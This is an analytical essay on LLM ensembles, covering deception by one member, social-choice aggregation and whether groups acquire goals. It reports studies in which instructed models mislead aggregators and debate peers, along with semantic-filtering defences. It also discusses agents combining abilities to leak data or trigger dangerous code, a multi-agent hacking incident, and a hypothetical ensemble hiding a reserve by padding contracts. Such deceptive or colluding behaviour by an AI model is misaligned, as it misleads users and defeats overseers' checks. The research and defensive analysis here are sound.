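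### One deceptive component

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested whether the honest members of an ensemble could outweigh a deceptive one, which could make the ensemble safer than a single model. It used a layered Mixture-of-Agents system in which three models answered first, three more rewrote the answers, and an aggregator produced the final answer. The ensemble was mixed, with mostly WizardLM, Llama and Mixtral models as members.

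The ensemble scored 49.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of typical user requests, when all its members were honest. When Wolf and colleagues instructed one model in the second layer, Llama 3.1 405B, to mislead the aggregator, the score fell to 37.9 percent. The aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, scores 38.1 percent on its own, so one deceptive member out of seven eliminated the whole benefit of combining the models.

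The second benchmark, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not read the passage and had to rely on the other models. In the most severe case, the three models advising the aggregator each had only part of the passage, and one of them argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 44.3 percent. Mixtral, the aggregator in this test, scored 37.9 percent without help.

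The damage was much smaller when all the advisers could read the whole passage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, one deceptive model lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 percent. Deception reduced accuracy less for larger aggregators on these questions, but on AlpacaEval their scores fell about as much as those of smaller ones.

The position of the deceptive models also mattered. Three of them reduced accuracy to 23.2 percent when placed in the first layer, but only to 64.2 percent when placed in the second. In the second layer, they read truthful answers first, which made their own answers less misleading. When they ignored those answers, being closer to the aggregator made them more effective.

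Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that did not require knowing which model was deceptive. One of the most effective defences divides the advisers' answers into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller group before the aggregator sees it. This raised accuracy on QuALITY from 44 to 82 percent, about 10 points below the honest ensemble. Another defence, a majority vote over answers that the aggregator wrote from different subsets of the advice, reached only 61 percent. On AlpacaEval, discarding the smaller group restored the full score, at 50.2 percent.

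The defence removes what the minority contributes, whether or not the minority is deceptive. Like a majority vote, it can therefore strengthen the values that most components share.

### An honest member from another family

Wolf and colleagues did not compare their mixed ensemble with a clone group, so their results don't show whether mixing made it more or less vulnerable. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on problems with known answers. Three models debated each problem over several rounds. The clone group was three copies of Llama 3.1 70B. In the mixed groups, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy and acted either honestly or deceptively.

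The table shows how the honest members revised their answers after the first exchange, as shares of all the answers they could have changed, and their final accuracy. The problems came from MATH-hard, a set of difficult mathematics questions.

| Group | Changed to a wrong answer | Changed to the correct answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llamas | 11.0% | 1.3% | 42% |
| Two Llamas and an honest outsider | 14.8% | 27.3% | 71% |
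| Two Llamas and a deceptive outsider | 39.8% | 4.4% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues focus on the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer. This share was 89 percent in a group of three clones, 35 percent when an honest outsider replaced one clone, and 90 percent when a deceptive outsider did. This measure doesn't account for how often answers changed. The clones rarely changed their answers, while the group with the deceptive outsider did so more than three times as often. Wrong changes therefore rose from 11 to about 40 percent of all opportunities to change an answer.

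The choice of measure affects how much an operator has to trust the outsider. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the highest probability of deception at which adding an outsider still reduces the expected share of harmful changes. With the figures for Llama, that probability is 98 percent. If the measure is final accuracy instead, an honest outsider raises it by 29 points and a deceptive one lowers it by 20, so adding the outsider raises expected accuracy only if the probability of deception is below 29/49, or 59 percent. The true threshold is probably lower, because the 71 percent appears to include the honest outsider's own answers.

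Replacing Llama with GPT-4.1 produced a smaller effect in the same direction. The share of harmful changes was 74 percent in the clone group, 59 percent with an honest outsider and 76 percent with a deceptive one.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested groups that already contained a deceptive copy of the same model. They counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on problems that all the honest members had first answered correctly. This happened 13.6 percent of the time in groups of three honest Llamas, and 30.8 percent of the time in groups of two honest Llamas and one deceptive one. Replacing one of the two honest Llamas with gpt-oss-120b lowered the figure to 6.1 percent.

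The new member counts as one of the honest members, so part of the improvement could come from its own reliability, but not all of it. If at least one of two honest Llamas gives up a correct answer on 30.8 percent of the problems, they must average at least 15.4 percent each. Replacing one of them with a model that never gave up a correct answer would still leave about 15 percent. The actual figure was less than half of that, so the remaining Llama probably kept more of its correct answers too. The comparison is imperfect because the set of problems that all the honest members first got right also changed.

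The protection was weaker in other tests. For GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark, the deceptive copy raised the rate of lost answers only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, and the honest outsider lowered it to 5.4 percent. On SciBench, a set of science problems, the deceptive copy raised the clone group's rate from 0.4 to 7.3 percent, and the outsider lowered it only to 2.6 percent.

The improvement may come from the outsider's ability rather than its different training. A test with a stronger honest model from the same family could separate the two explanations. In mathematics, an honest member can also check a misleading answer by solving the problem again, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about values.

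## Group preferences that no member holds

A group can form preferences that none of its members hold, even if it only combines their preferences by a fixed voting or averaging rule. Voting theorists and economists showed this for groups of people, but their results apply to any members that rank options, including language models.

A group makes a new choice when it picks an option that no member would have picked. It has a new ranking when it orders the options in a way that no member does. It has a new final end when it favours, for its own sake, something that no member cares about. Compromise between members can explain a new choice or ranking, but not a new final end.

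Researchers can test for a new goal by offering the group two options between which every member is indifferent. Suppose three models have no preference about whether a national ministry or an international agency collects a carbon tax, but the ensemble recommends the agency every time. The three models' preferences can't explain that choice, so something else in the system favours the agency.

### Majorities that run in a circle

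Suppose three models rank a carbon tax (x), tradable permits (y) and direct regulation (z). The first ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. By two votes to one, the group prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. These group preferences form a cycle, even though each model's own ranking is consistent.

If a system compares x with y and then compares the winner with z, z wins. Whichever pair it compares first, the option left out wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. Each option is one model's favourite, so none of these outcomes is a new choice. The circle leaves the group without any ranking, so it isn't a new ranking either.

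The French mathematician Condorcet described such circles in 1785. Barnett's *The French Connection* reproduces his example of 60 voters, of whom 23 rank candidate A first, 19 B and 18 C. In their full rankings, 42 voters prefer B to C, 35 prefer C to A, and 33 prefer A to B. Condorcet proposed accepting the largest majorities first and disregarding the weakest if it contradicts them. Dropping the majority for A over B leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins, although A had the most first-choice votes. This rule can't settle the three-model example, where all the majorities are the same size. Scholars still debate how Condorcet meant it to work with more than three candidates.

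With three models and three options, a circle in the group's preferences can form only if every model has a different favourite, because an option that two of them rank first wins both its comparisons. If each model independently picked one of the six possible orders at random, a circle would appear in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 percent. Models from different developers often give the same answer to everyday questions, so circles are more likely when a request involves a close conflict between values.

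A circle also requires the system to decide each pair separately. By default, LLM-Blender adds up the margins, which always produces an order, apart from ties. If the system instead compares the current winner with the next candidate, the order of comparisons could decide the final winner whenever the ranker's judgements form a circle.

A group's preferences can also be circular if it adopts every preference to which no member objects. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden shows that this can happen under the principle that one thing is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. "Not worse" here includes cases where a person can't rank the two things. Suppose one model prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x, and none of them can rank any other pair. A system that combined them under this principle would prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.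 Requiring the other models to find the preferred option at least as good removes the circle, but the system then can't rank any of the three pairs.

### Adding up utilities

Adding members' numerical scores avoids circular group preferences. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed when a group has to combine its members' preferences this way. His theorem concerns gambles, options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. An agent maximises expected utility if it ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose model A does this and gives a carbon tax a utility of 1, aid to coal towns 0, and the two combined 0.7. It then ranks the combination equal to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the tax alone and a 30 percent chance of the aid alone.

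The theorem assumes that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does so too, and that they all use the same probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant:

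W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Under the indifference condition, two options that give every member the same utility must also have the same group utility, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Suppose model B gives the tax 0, the aid 1 and the combination 0.7. An even gamble between the tax and the aid then has an expected utility of 0.5 for each model. The gamble's group utility must be halfway between those of the tax and the aid, and any other option that gives both models 0.5 must have the same group utility as the gamble. A weighted sum is the only kind of formula that meets these requirements for every gamble.

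| Option | Model A | Model B | Group, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Aid to coal towns | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tax combined with aid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The group chooses the combination, which is neither model's favourite, whenever A's share of the weight is between 30 and 70 percent. If A's share is 60 percent, the group also has a ranking that neither model has, with the combination first, the tax second and the aid last. But it has no new final goal, because its utility rises only with things that A or B already values.

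The theorem's indifference condition assumes that groups have no ends of their own, so the theorem doesn't prove that they lack them. A group that cared about something its members ignored would violate the condition by preferring one of two options that left them all indifferent.

The condition still allows negative weights. Suppose a group subtracts half of B's utility from A's, perhaps because its designers distrust B. When A is indifferent between two options, the group prefers the one B ranks lower. If B values aid to coal towns and A is indifferent to it, the group opposes that aid even though neither model does. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further condition. It is enough to require that the group prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and all the others are indifferent.

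Another premise, that the group itself maximises expected utility, rules out a concern for fairness between members. Harsanyi relied on the axiom that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as before. Suppose a grant can go to only one of two towns, and the group considers both results equally good. The axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the grant to the first town. Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both towns a fair chance.

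If model A prefers to give the grant to the first town and model B prefers to give it to the second, neither prefers the toss to its own favourite. A group that prefers the toss to both certain results therefore has a preference that neither model has. If the group values fairness for its own sake and neither model does, it also has a new goal. An aggregator instructed to treat all the models fairly might behave this way, though the goal would then come from whoever wrote the instructions. Harsanyi replied that a group's judgements should meet ordinary standards of rationality but, as the economist Amartya Sen answered, the dispute is about what those standards are.

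Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure what a group ought to add up. A model's choices among gambles show its attitude to risk, but not how strongly it favours each outcome. Suppose the strength of each model's preference is the cube of its utility. The models would rank all the options as before, but the combination would score only 0.343 with each model, or 0.686 in total, compared with 1 for the tax or the aid. A group maximising total strength of preference would then reject the combination. Mongin and Pivato consider this objection inconclusive, because further assumptions might justify treating the utilities as measures of strength of preference, even though expected utility alone doesn't.

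### Agreement for opposite reasons

The group members in Harsanyi's theorem may have different preferences, but they assign the same probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) examines what happens when their probabilities differ too.

Suppose a carbon tax will close a region's coal plants if gas stays cheap, and will leave them open otherwise. Model A gives cheap gas a probability of 0.9. It values the tax at +1 if the plants close and −1 if they stay open, because it sees no point in a tax that leaves them running. Model B gives cheap gas a probability of only 0.1 and has the opposite values, because it wants the revenue without the job losses. Introducing the tax costs 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The expected values are

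A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.1 = 0.7

B: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Both models approve the tax. If the group averages their beliefs and values instead, it gives cheap gas a probability of 0.5 and either result a value of 0. The expected value of the tax is then −0.1, so the group rejects it even though both models support it.

The group's choice is new, but its goals are not, since it considers only the plants and the cost. The result depends on how the system combines the answers. A majority vote on the models' recommendations approves the tax, but an aggregator that works from separate notes on each model's forecasts and priorities might reject it. If a system took its forecast from B and its values from A, the expected value would fall to −0.9.

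Adding the two expected values, as in Harsanyi's formula, would give A's values nine times the weight of B's if gas stays cheap, and the reverse if it doesn't. The group would then treat closing the plants as a gain when gas is cheap and a loss when it is expensive, although neither model's values change with the price of gas in this way.

A group with one set of beliefs and values could still approve this tax if it gave the same model enough weight in both. Mongin proved that this doesn't work in general. He used the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that an agent acts on a single set of probabilities and a single set of utilities. Suppose two members have different beliefs and different values but agree on at least one comparison between plans. If the group follows Savage's axioms and always respects its members' unanimous strict preferences, it has to adopt one member's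 beliefs or one member's values outright. If it must also follow one member's preference whenever the other is indifferent, no such group is possible. With more members there can be exceptions, for instance when one member's values are a weighted combination of the others'.

Relaxing the axioms only partly helps. According to Mongin and Pivato, later work found that the conflict remains even if the members and the group are required only to prefer a plan that turns out better in every possible case. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* lets the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances. The conflict disappears if that dependence has no limits, but an agent's choices then no longer reveal its probabilities. When Mongin added enough structure to identify the probabilities again, a more limited form of the conflict returned.

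### When unanimity should bind

These results are a problem for the Pareto principle, which holds that a group should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that members' agreement on a conclusion gives the group no reason to adopt it if they agree for opposite reasons. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity.

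In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the traditional way of life. The other wants to keep that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because the organisation's reasons have to come from the people's reasons, which conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but someone has to judge it on other grounds.

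Better information would end this agreement. If everyone learned that the bridge would destroy the old way of life, only one group would still want it. Similarly, models A and B would stop agreeing if both had the correct future price of gas.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't, so both support the bridge. Mongin again denies that their agreement settles the matter. But no new fact would change either group's mind, and the parties to many ordinary compromises also agree for different reasons. For example, model A supports the tax combined with aid mainly for the tax, and model B supports it mainly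 for the aid.

Some economists apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and let the group form its own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that what counts as an outcome in one description is still uncertain in a more detailed one. For example, "the plants close" might be an outcome, but what happens to the workers is still unknown. Hild and colleagues constructed a case in which the group's preference keeps reversing as the description becomes more detailed.

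Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preference only when a plan's results depend on events to which all the members give the same probability. This excludes the carbon-tax case, because A and B disagree about the price of gas. Under this restriction, the group's values are a weighted sum of the members' values, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

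Agreement can still mislead when members have different evidence, as a numerical example from Mongin and Pivato shows. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent. One model reads a log that rules out the third fault, and another reads a test report that rules out the first. Each then gives the second fault a probability of 4 percent. Both prefer a repair that fixes the first and third faults, which they give a 96 percent chance of working, to one that fixes only the second. Their values and relevant probabilities match, so under the restricted principle the group should follow their preference. But the two documents together prove that the machine has the second fault, which the preferred repair would not fix. *Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 paper, calls this problem "complementary ignorance" in its discussion of how restricted unanimity can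 fail.

Mixed ensembles could face this problem when each model runs its own web searches and sends the aggregator only a recommendation. Sending the evidence as well would help. Exchanging probabilities can sometimes be enough, because a model that has information about which tests the others could have run may be able to infer what they found.

The rule for combining beliefs also matters when new evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can keep its preferences rational at a single moment and as it learns if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Suppose models A and B give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then both receive evidence that is twice as likely if the event is true. A geometric average of their beliefs gives the event a probability of 67 percent whether the group pools before or after the models update.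 A linear average gives 67 percent if the group pools first, but 56 percent if the models update first. Dietrich's method doesn't restore the models' unanimous approval of the carbon tax, because equally weighted beliefs and values still give the tax an expected value of −0.1.

A unanimous recommendation is therefore more persuasive if the models also agree on their forecasts and priorities. Operators can detect some spurious agreement by asking for these separately, but the reasons a model states are imperfect evidence of its priorities, as Chandak and colleagues' medical cases showed.

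### Premises that fail for language models

All three results assume that each member has consistent preferences, which language models don't always have. Suppose a model ranks three policies as x, y, z in a third of its replies, as y, z, x in another third, and as z, x, y in the rest. Three copies that each reply once will form a majority circle 22 percent of the time, and a very large group of copies will almost always form one. A circle in a mixed ensemble is therefore weak evidence that mixing model families caused it, unless groups made up of copies of each component model produce fewer circles.

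Harsanyi recognised that people's choices don't always satisfy his axioms, and suggested using the preferences they would have with perfect information, logic and care. For a model, researchers might average its choices over many replies and both orders of the options. Harsanyi's theorem could apply to these averaged preferences if they satisfied the axioms, but a working ensemble combines the models' actual replies.

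Models also lack a common scale of utility. If we multiply A's utilities by ten, the carbon tax scores 10 in total and the combination only 7.7, so the group switches to the tax although neither model's preferences have changed. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices don't solve this problem, because a large gap between two outcomes can mean that a model chooses one of them very consistently, not that its preference is stronger than another model's.

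One solution is to rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) derives this rule from a set of axioms. Under it, a model that barely distinguishes between the options has as much influence as one with strong preferences. The result can also depend on which options are included. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy, which A rates at −9 on its original scale and B rates at 0. After rescaling, A's utilities for the tax, the aid and the combination become 1, 0.9 and 0.97. The aid now scores 1.9 in total and the combination 1.67, so adding a policy that nobody would choose has changed the group's favourite from the combination to the aid. The choice of scale can therefore produce new choices and rankings, but it can't produce a new end as long as all the weights are positive.

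An aggregator with its own values can give an ensemble a preference that none of the combined models holds. If models A and B are indifferent between a short report and a long one, but the aggregator always prefers the long one, the ensemble will favour length. If the aggregator counts as a member, its utility becomes another term in the sum, and the ensemble has no end that its components lack. An end is new to the whole system only if the aggregator doesn't have it either. The theorems don't rule out such an end, because they assume that the group's preferences depend only on those of its members.

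## Whether mixed systems acquire goals of their own

The theorems about combining preferences allow for a goal that only the whole system has, but they don't show how to recognise one. Suppose an ensemble of three models and an aggregator decides each month how a government spends its carbon-tax revenue. Nobody asked it to save, yet about a tenth of the money always remains unspent. The ensemble might be trying to build a reserve. Or each model might round its cost estimates up, which leaves money over even though nothing in the system aims at a reserve.

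### What would count as evidence

Keeping a reserve looks more like a goal if the ensemble still does it when conditions change, such as when revenue doubles or prices fall. Engineers could run a better test by correcting the rounded-up estimates that usually produce the reserve and seeing whether money still goes unspent. If the ensemble then kept a reserve by delaying payments or padding a maintenance contract, rounding could no longer explain it.

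Engineers could also replace each model in turn, including the aggregator, with one from another family. If the reserve disappeared when a particular model was replaced, it probably depended on that model's dispositions. If it survived every replacement, it would seem to come from how the system is organised, much as a company can keep its aims when its staff change.

However, replacing models can mislead in both directions. If every available model tends to save, the group will keep its reserve after each swap even though the tendency didn't arise from combining them, so researchers also have to test the models alone. A real group goal could also disappear when one model is replaced, because it may depend on a particular pair of models even if neither pursues it alone.

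In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has representations of how things are and motivations about how things should be, and acts on both to bring the world into line with its motivations. A simple robot that detects fallen cylinders and sets them upright qualifies. List and Pettit argue that organised groups can qualify too, but that a group's attitudes can't just be the majority view on each question. The table shows why, using three models that each recommend a carbon tax only if they accept both premises.

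| | The tax will cut emissions | Compensation will reach poor households | Adopt the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To stay consistent, the group has to overrule one of these majorities. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it adopts a tax that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit take this as a sign that group agents have some autonomy from their members. But the members' judgements and the voting procedure still fully determine the group's position, and the tax serves only considerations that the members already accept. The example therefore shows that a group can hold a judgement most of its members reject, but not that it can have an end none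 of them has.

### The deflationary reply

A sceptic could accept all the observations about the reserve and still say that the ensemble produces outcomes without having a goal. Rivers reach the sea across very different terrain and take another course when a landslide blocks the channel. Gravity and the slope of the land fully explain their paths, so nobody has to credit them with a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance suggests how to settle such disputes. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can use this strategy to predict that it will protect its queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The strategy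 adds little for a river or a thermostat, whose behaviour has a simpler explanation.

Before blocking the ensemble's usual way of saving, researchers could write down two forecasts of what it will do next. The first would use only what they know about each model's rounding habits and how the aggregator responds to the models' answers. The second would assume that the ensemble has the goal of keeping a reserve and will look for another way to build one. If the first forecast is equally accurate, attributing a goal to the group adds nothing. If only the second predicts the padded contract, anyone who doubts that the group has a goal has to explain why that forecast did better.

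The sceptic also needs a reason to treat groups differently from single models. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a system of agents viewed as a whole is just a bigger agent. If a group can't have a goal because its parts explain its behaviour, then a single language model can't have one either, since its behaviour comes from many arithmetical steps. The deflationary reply is therefore more convincing as a demand for better predictions than as a general argument against group goals.

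### How groups of copies came to accept more harm

Several experiments test the weaker claim that a group's values can differ from those of its members. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed the case for six rounds with instructions to reach a consensus, and each then gave a private rating.

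In personal dilemmas, someone directly harms one person to help more people, for example by pushing one person to save five. Groups rated such actions as more acceptable than single models did, with an estimated difference of 0.594 in log-odds. The odds of a rating above any given point were therefore about 1.8 times as high in groups. If a single model gave an action a rating of at least 5 in 30 percent of cases, a group would do so in about 44 percent. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. The effect varied widely between models, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

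The ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many. This counts against reading the shift as a new goal, because a group trying to save as many lives as possible would have the same reason to accept the harm in both kinds of dilemma. However, single models may already have rated the indirect harms as so acceptable that there was less room for change. The groups also only gave ratings and did not have to achieve an outcome, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would find other means when they met an obstacle.

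Keshmirian and colleagues print one full discussion in which two agents moved far from their initial ratings. In the dilemma they discussed, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands one over. The first agent gave handing over a child a rating of 2, and the second, after reading the first agent's argument, gave it a 3. Neither agent lowered its rating during the six rounds, and both ended at 6. The first agent then gave a 7 in private. Averaging the initial ratings could not have produced a 6, so the agents did more than compromise.

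Interaction may not be the only cause of the shift. The solo models answered once, whereas the group members wrote several arguments under instructions to reach a consensus. A single model that reconsidered its own answer six times might shift in the same direction. The instructions may also contribute, since Gemini's verdicts on the Reddit disputes changed under debate instructions before it had read anything from another model.

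Mixed ensembles should be compared with groups of copies of each model, rather than with each model alone. Suppose model A alone rates an action 3 and model B alone rates it 4. After discussion, two copies of A settle on 4.2, two copies of B on 5.0, and a mixed pair on 4.6. Comparing 4.6 with the solo ratings can make it seem that the mixed pair holds a value neither member has, but 4.6 is exactly halfway between the ratings from the two same-model pairs. Discussion then explains why the rating rose, and mixing the models only averaged the two results.

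### Opinions that leave their starting range

The same kind of movement occurs on questions of fact. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. These were also clone groups, each with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b. Every agent first gave probabilities for its five most likely diseases. In each of five further rounds, it read its own previous answer and that of one neighbour, then revised its probabilities. Each model went through all ten cases three times.

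If agents only moved towards one another, no probability could leave the range in which the group started. Pokharel and Dantu looked for runs in which some agent's probability for the correct disease went more than 0.10 beyond that range. This happened in 77 percent of the Llama runs, 23 percent of the Qwen runs and 27 percent of the gpt-oss runs. In one Llama run, the agents began with nearly identical opinions, and the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. However, the difference between the models depends on the threshold, because with a margin of 0.02, about three quarters of each model's runs left the range.

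To explain these movements, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent an anchor, a hidden opinion that keeps pulling on it whatever its neighbour writes. If x is the agent's current probability, n its neighbour's and b its anchor, the next probability is

x + α(n − x) + β(b − x),

where α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β that of the anchor's. Suppose all three copies start at 0.60 and have an anchor of 0.95. The neighbour's pull is then zero, because the copies agree. With a β of 0.34, the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama, the probability rises to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five.

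The anchors belong to the individual agents, so on this account the group moves outside the range of its members' first answers without having an opinion of its own. The result is new only compared with those first answers, which may have been poor indications of what each model would conclude after more thought. All the runs had three agents, so they can't show whether a single copy would have become just as confident by rereading its own answer for five rounds.

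The evidence for anchors is also limited to one model. Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in the third. For Llama, this explained 44 percent of the variation on average, compared with about 5 percent for formulas without a hidden anchor. For Qwen, it did no better than the simpler formulas, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the answers, without looking for them inside the models, and warn against treating them as verified beliefs. Llama's groups were also less accurate despite the movement, ending with the correct disease ranked first in 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for each of the other two models.

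Even in a mixed group, a final view outside the range of the members' starting views would rule out only simple averaging. A group can leave that range without having a goal, either through logarithmic pooling of different starting views or because members with separate evidence become more confident together.

### Tipping points in a simulated community

Values can also affect what happens to a group without changing what its members want. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 residents, all copies of GPT-4o in the main experiments. Each day, every resident chose one of three factories to work in, and each factory divided its output equally among its workers. Residents could also send messages, give resources away or attack one another. Each resident needed about one unit of resources a day, started with enough for about eight days, and dropped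 out of the community if it had none left. At the start, the three factories could together produce at most 25 units a day, and a factory with few workers produced far less than its maximum, so output at first fell short of what the 25 residents needed.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time from a standard list of ten human values, and measured the average population over the simulation. When they removed benevolence from every resident, the community quickly collapsed. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population low, and removing tradition led to a brief boom.

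The researchers then changed a value in 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the residents. The population changed abruptly when about 25 percent of residents lacked benevolence, or when about 75 percent had a stronger desire for power. Outcomes did not simply follow the average of the residents' values, since removing benevolence from a quarter of them would then have had only a quarter of the effect of removing it from all. The thresholds are rough because the researchers tested only four levels, and they caution that the thresholds vary between models. They also designed the simulation as a stress test, in which survival depends more on cooperation than it would in a richer environment.

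The community as a whole produced the collapse, but nothing suggests that collapse was its goal. Residents who attack others to secure their own supplies can ruin everyone without wanting to, just as fishing crews can empty a lake they all depend on.

The stable communities are a harder case because they partly fit the description of a system with a goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated a population level that an ordinary community tends to return to, and a lower level below which it tends to collapse. The two levels were 19.0 residents apart in ordinary communities and only 5.4 apart when the residents lacked benevolence. A community that regains its size after a loss restores an outcome, but a fish population can do the same without having a goal, because fewer fish leave more food for each. Researchers could test for a goal by blocking the usual way of recovering and seeing whether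 the residents organise another one. Even if they did, each resident might already have the goal of keeping the community alive, so the goal would not be new to the group.

The residents' values came from prompts, so this was not a mixture of model families. A mixed community could reach a similar threshold if one family's models were much less benevolent than the others. Replacing a few residents with models from that family could then change the outcome far more than expected from the change in the residents' average values. The result might look like a new goal even though it came from a small change in the mix.

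### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

Groups can also do things that none of their members can do alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden outcome and still reach it together. In the smallest example, a forbidden outcome f requires two abilities, u₁ and u₂. One agent has u₁ and the other has u₂, so they can reach f only by combining their abilities.

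For instance, one agent might be able to read a company's salary records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. Each passes a check for whether it can leak salaries, but together they can leak them. This kind of failure occurs only when the outcome requires both abilities, because if one were enough, the agent that had it would have failed its own check. Spera acknowledges that computer security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

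The proof concerns only which outcomes the agents can reach. Spera calls the forbidden outcome a goal, but the term refers to an ability the system could acquire, whether or not any agent wants it. A leak could happen because one agent attaches a file to a routine report and the other forwards the report as instructed. To show that the pair has the goal of leaking salaries, researchers would have to block the email account and see whether the agents found another way to get the records out. The theorem also doesn't depend on mixing model families, since two copies of one model with different tools satisfy its conditions.

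In a second proof, which uses communication, Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that sends a particular number and another that runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own trigger number. Both are harmless alone, and together they are dangerous only when the numbers match. Whether an agent is safe in a group can therefore depend on its partner, so no list of approved agents can identify exactly the safe pairs. But the receiving agent is following a rule it had from the start, so the two agents again produce a dangerous result together without having a joint goal.

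Franco and Gershenson compare this with a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and many of them joined an attack. They suggest that the behaviour spread from agent to agent like an infection. If so, each agent that joined may have adopted the aim from the messages it read. The attack would then be a coordinated effort towards a goal that many agents shared, and researchers could explain it without supposing that the group had a separate goal of its own.

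### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Solo models, clone groups and mixed groups would all have to attempt the same tasks. Three models can form ten different panels of three members: three clone groups, six with two copies of one model and one of another, and one with all three models. If an aggregator writes the final answer, each model should take that role in turn, which makes thirty systems. The solo models should get the same instructions and number of rounds as the groups, with their own earlier answers in place of other agents' messages.

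GPT, Claude and Gemini have already judged the same Reddit disputes alone and in mixed groups. Debates between copies of each model would show how much of the change in verdicts came from interaction. If the mixed group's verdicts fall within the range of the three same-model groups, averaging or the dominance of one model could explain them. Verdicts outside that range would be evidence that mixing models from different developers matters, though they could reflect a new value rather than a goal.

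Researchers could search for goals by giving the groups tasks that can end in either of two outcomes. They would choose outcomes between which every solo model is indifferent, ask for neither, and look for groups that consistently bring about the same one. With 200 such pairs and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about ten would appear to show a preference by chance, so researchers would need to retest each candidate on new tasks. They would then block the group's usual means of reaching the outcome and replace its components one at a time. The table shows how they might interpret the results.

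| Which systems pursue the outcome, even when blocked | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One of the solo models | That model already has the goal |
| Clone groups but no solo model | The goal comes from interaction |
| Only mixed groups, until a particular model leaves | That model, or its pairing with another, is essential |
| Only mixed groups, whichever model leaves | The goal comes from how the mixed system is organised |

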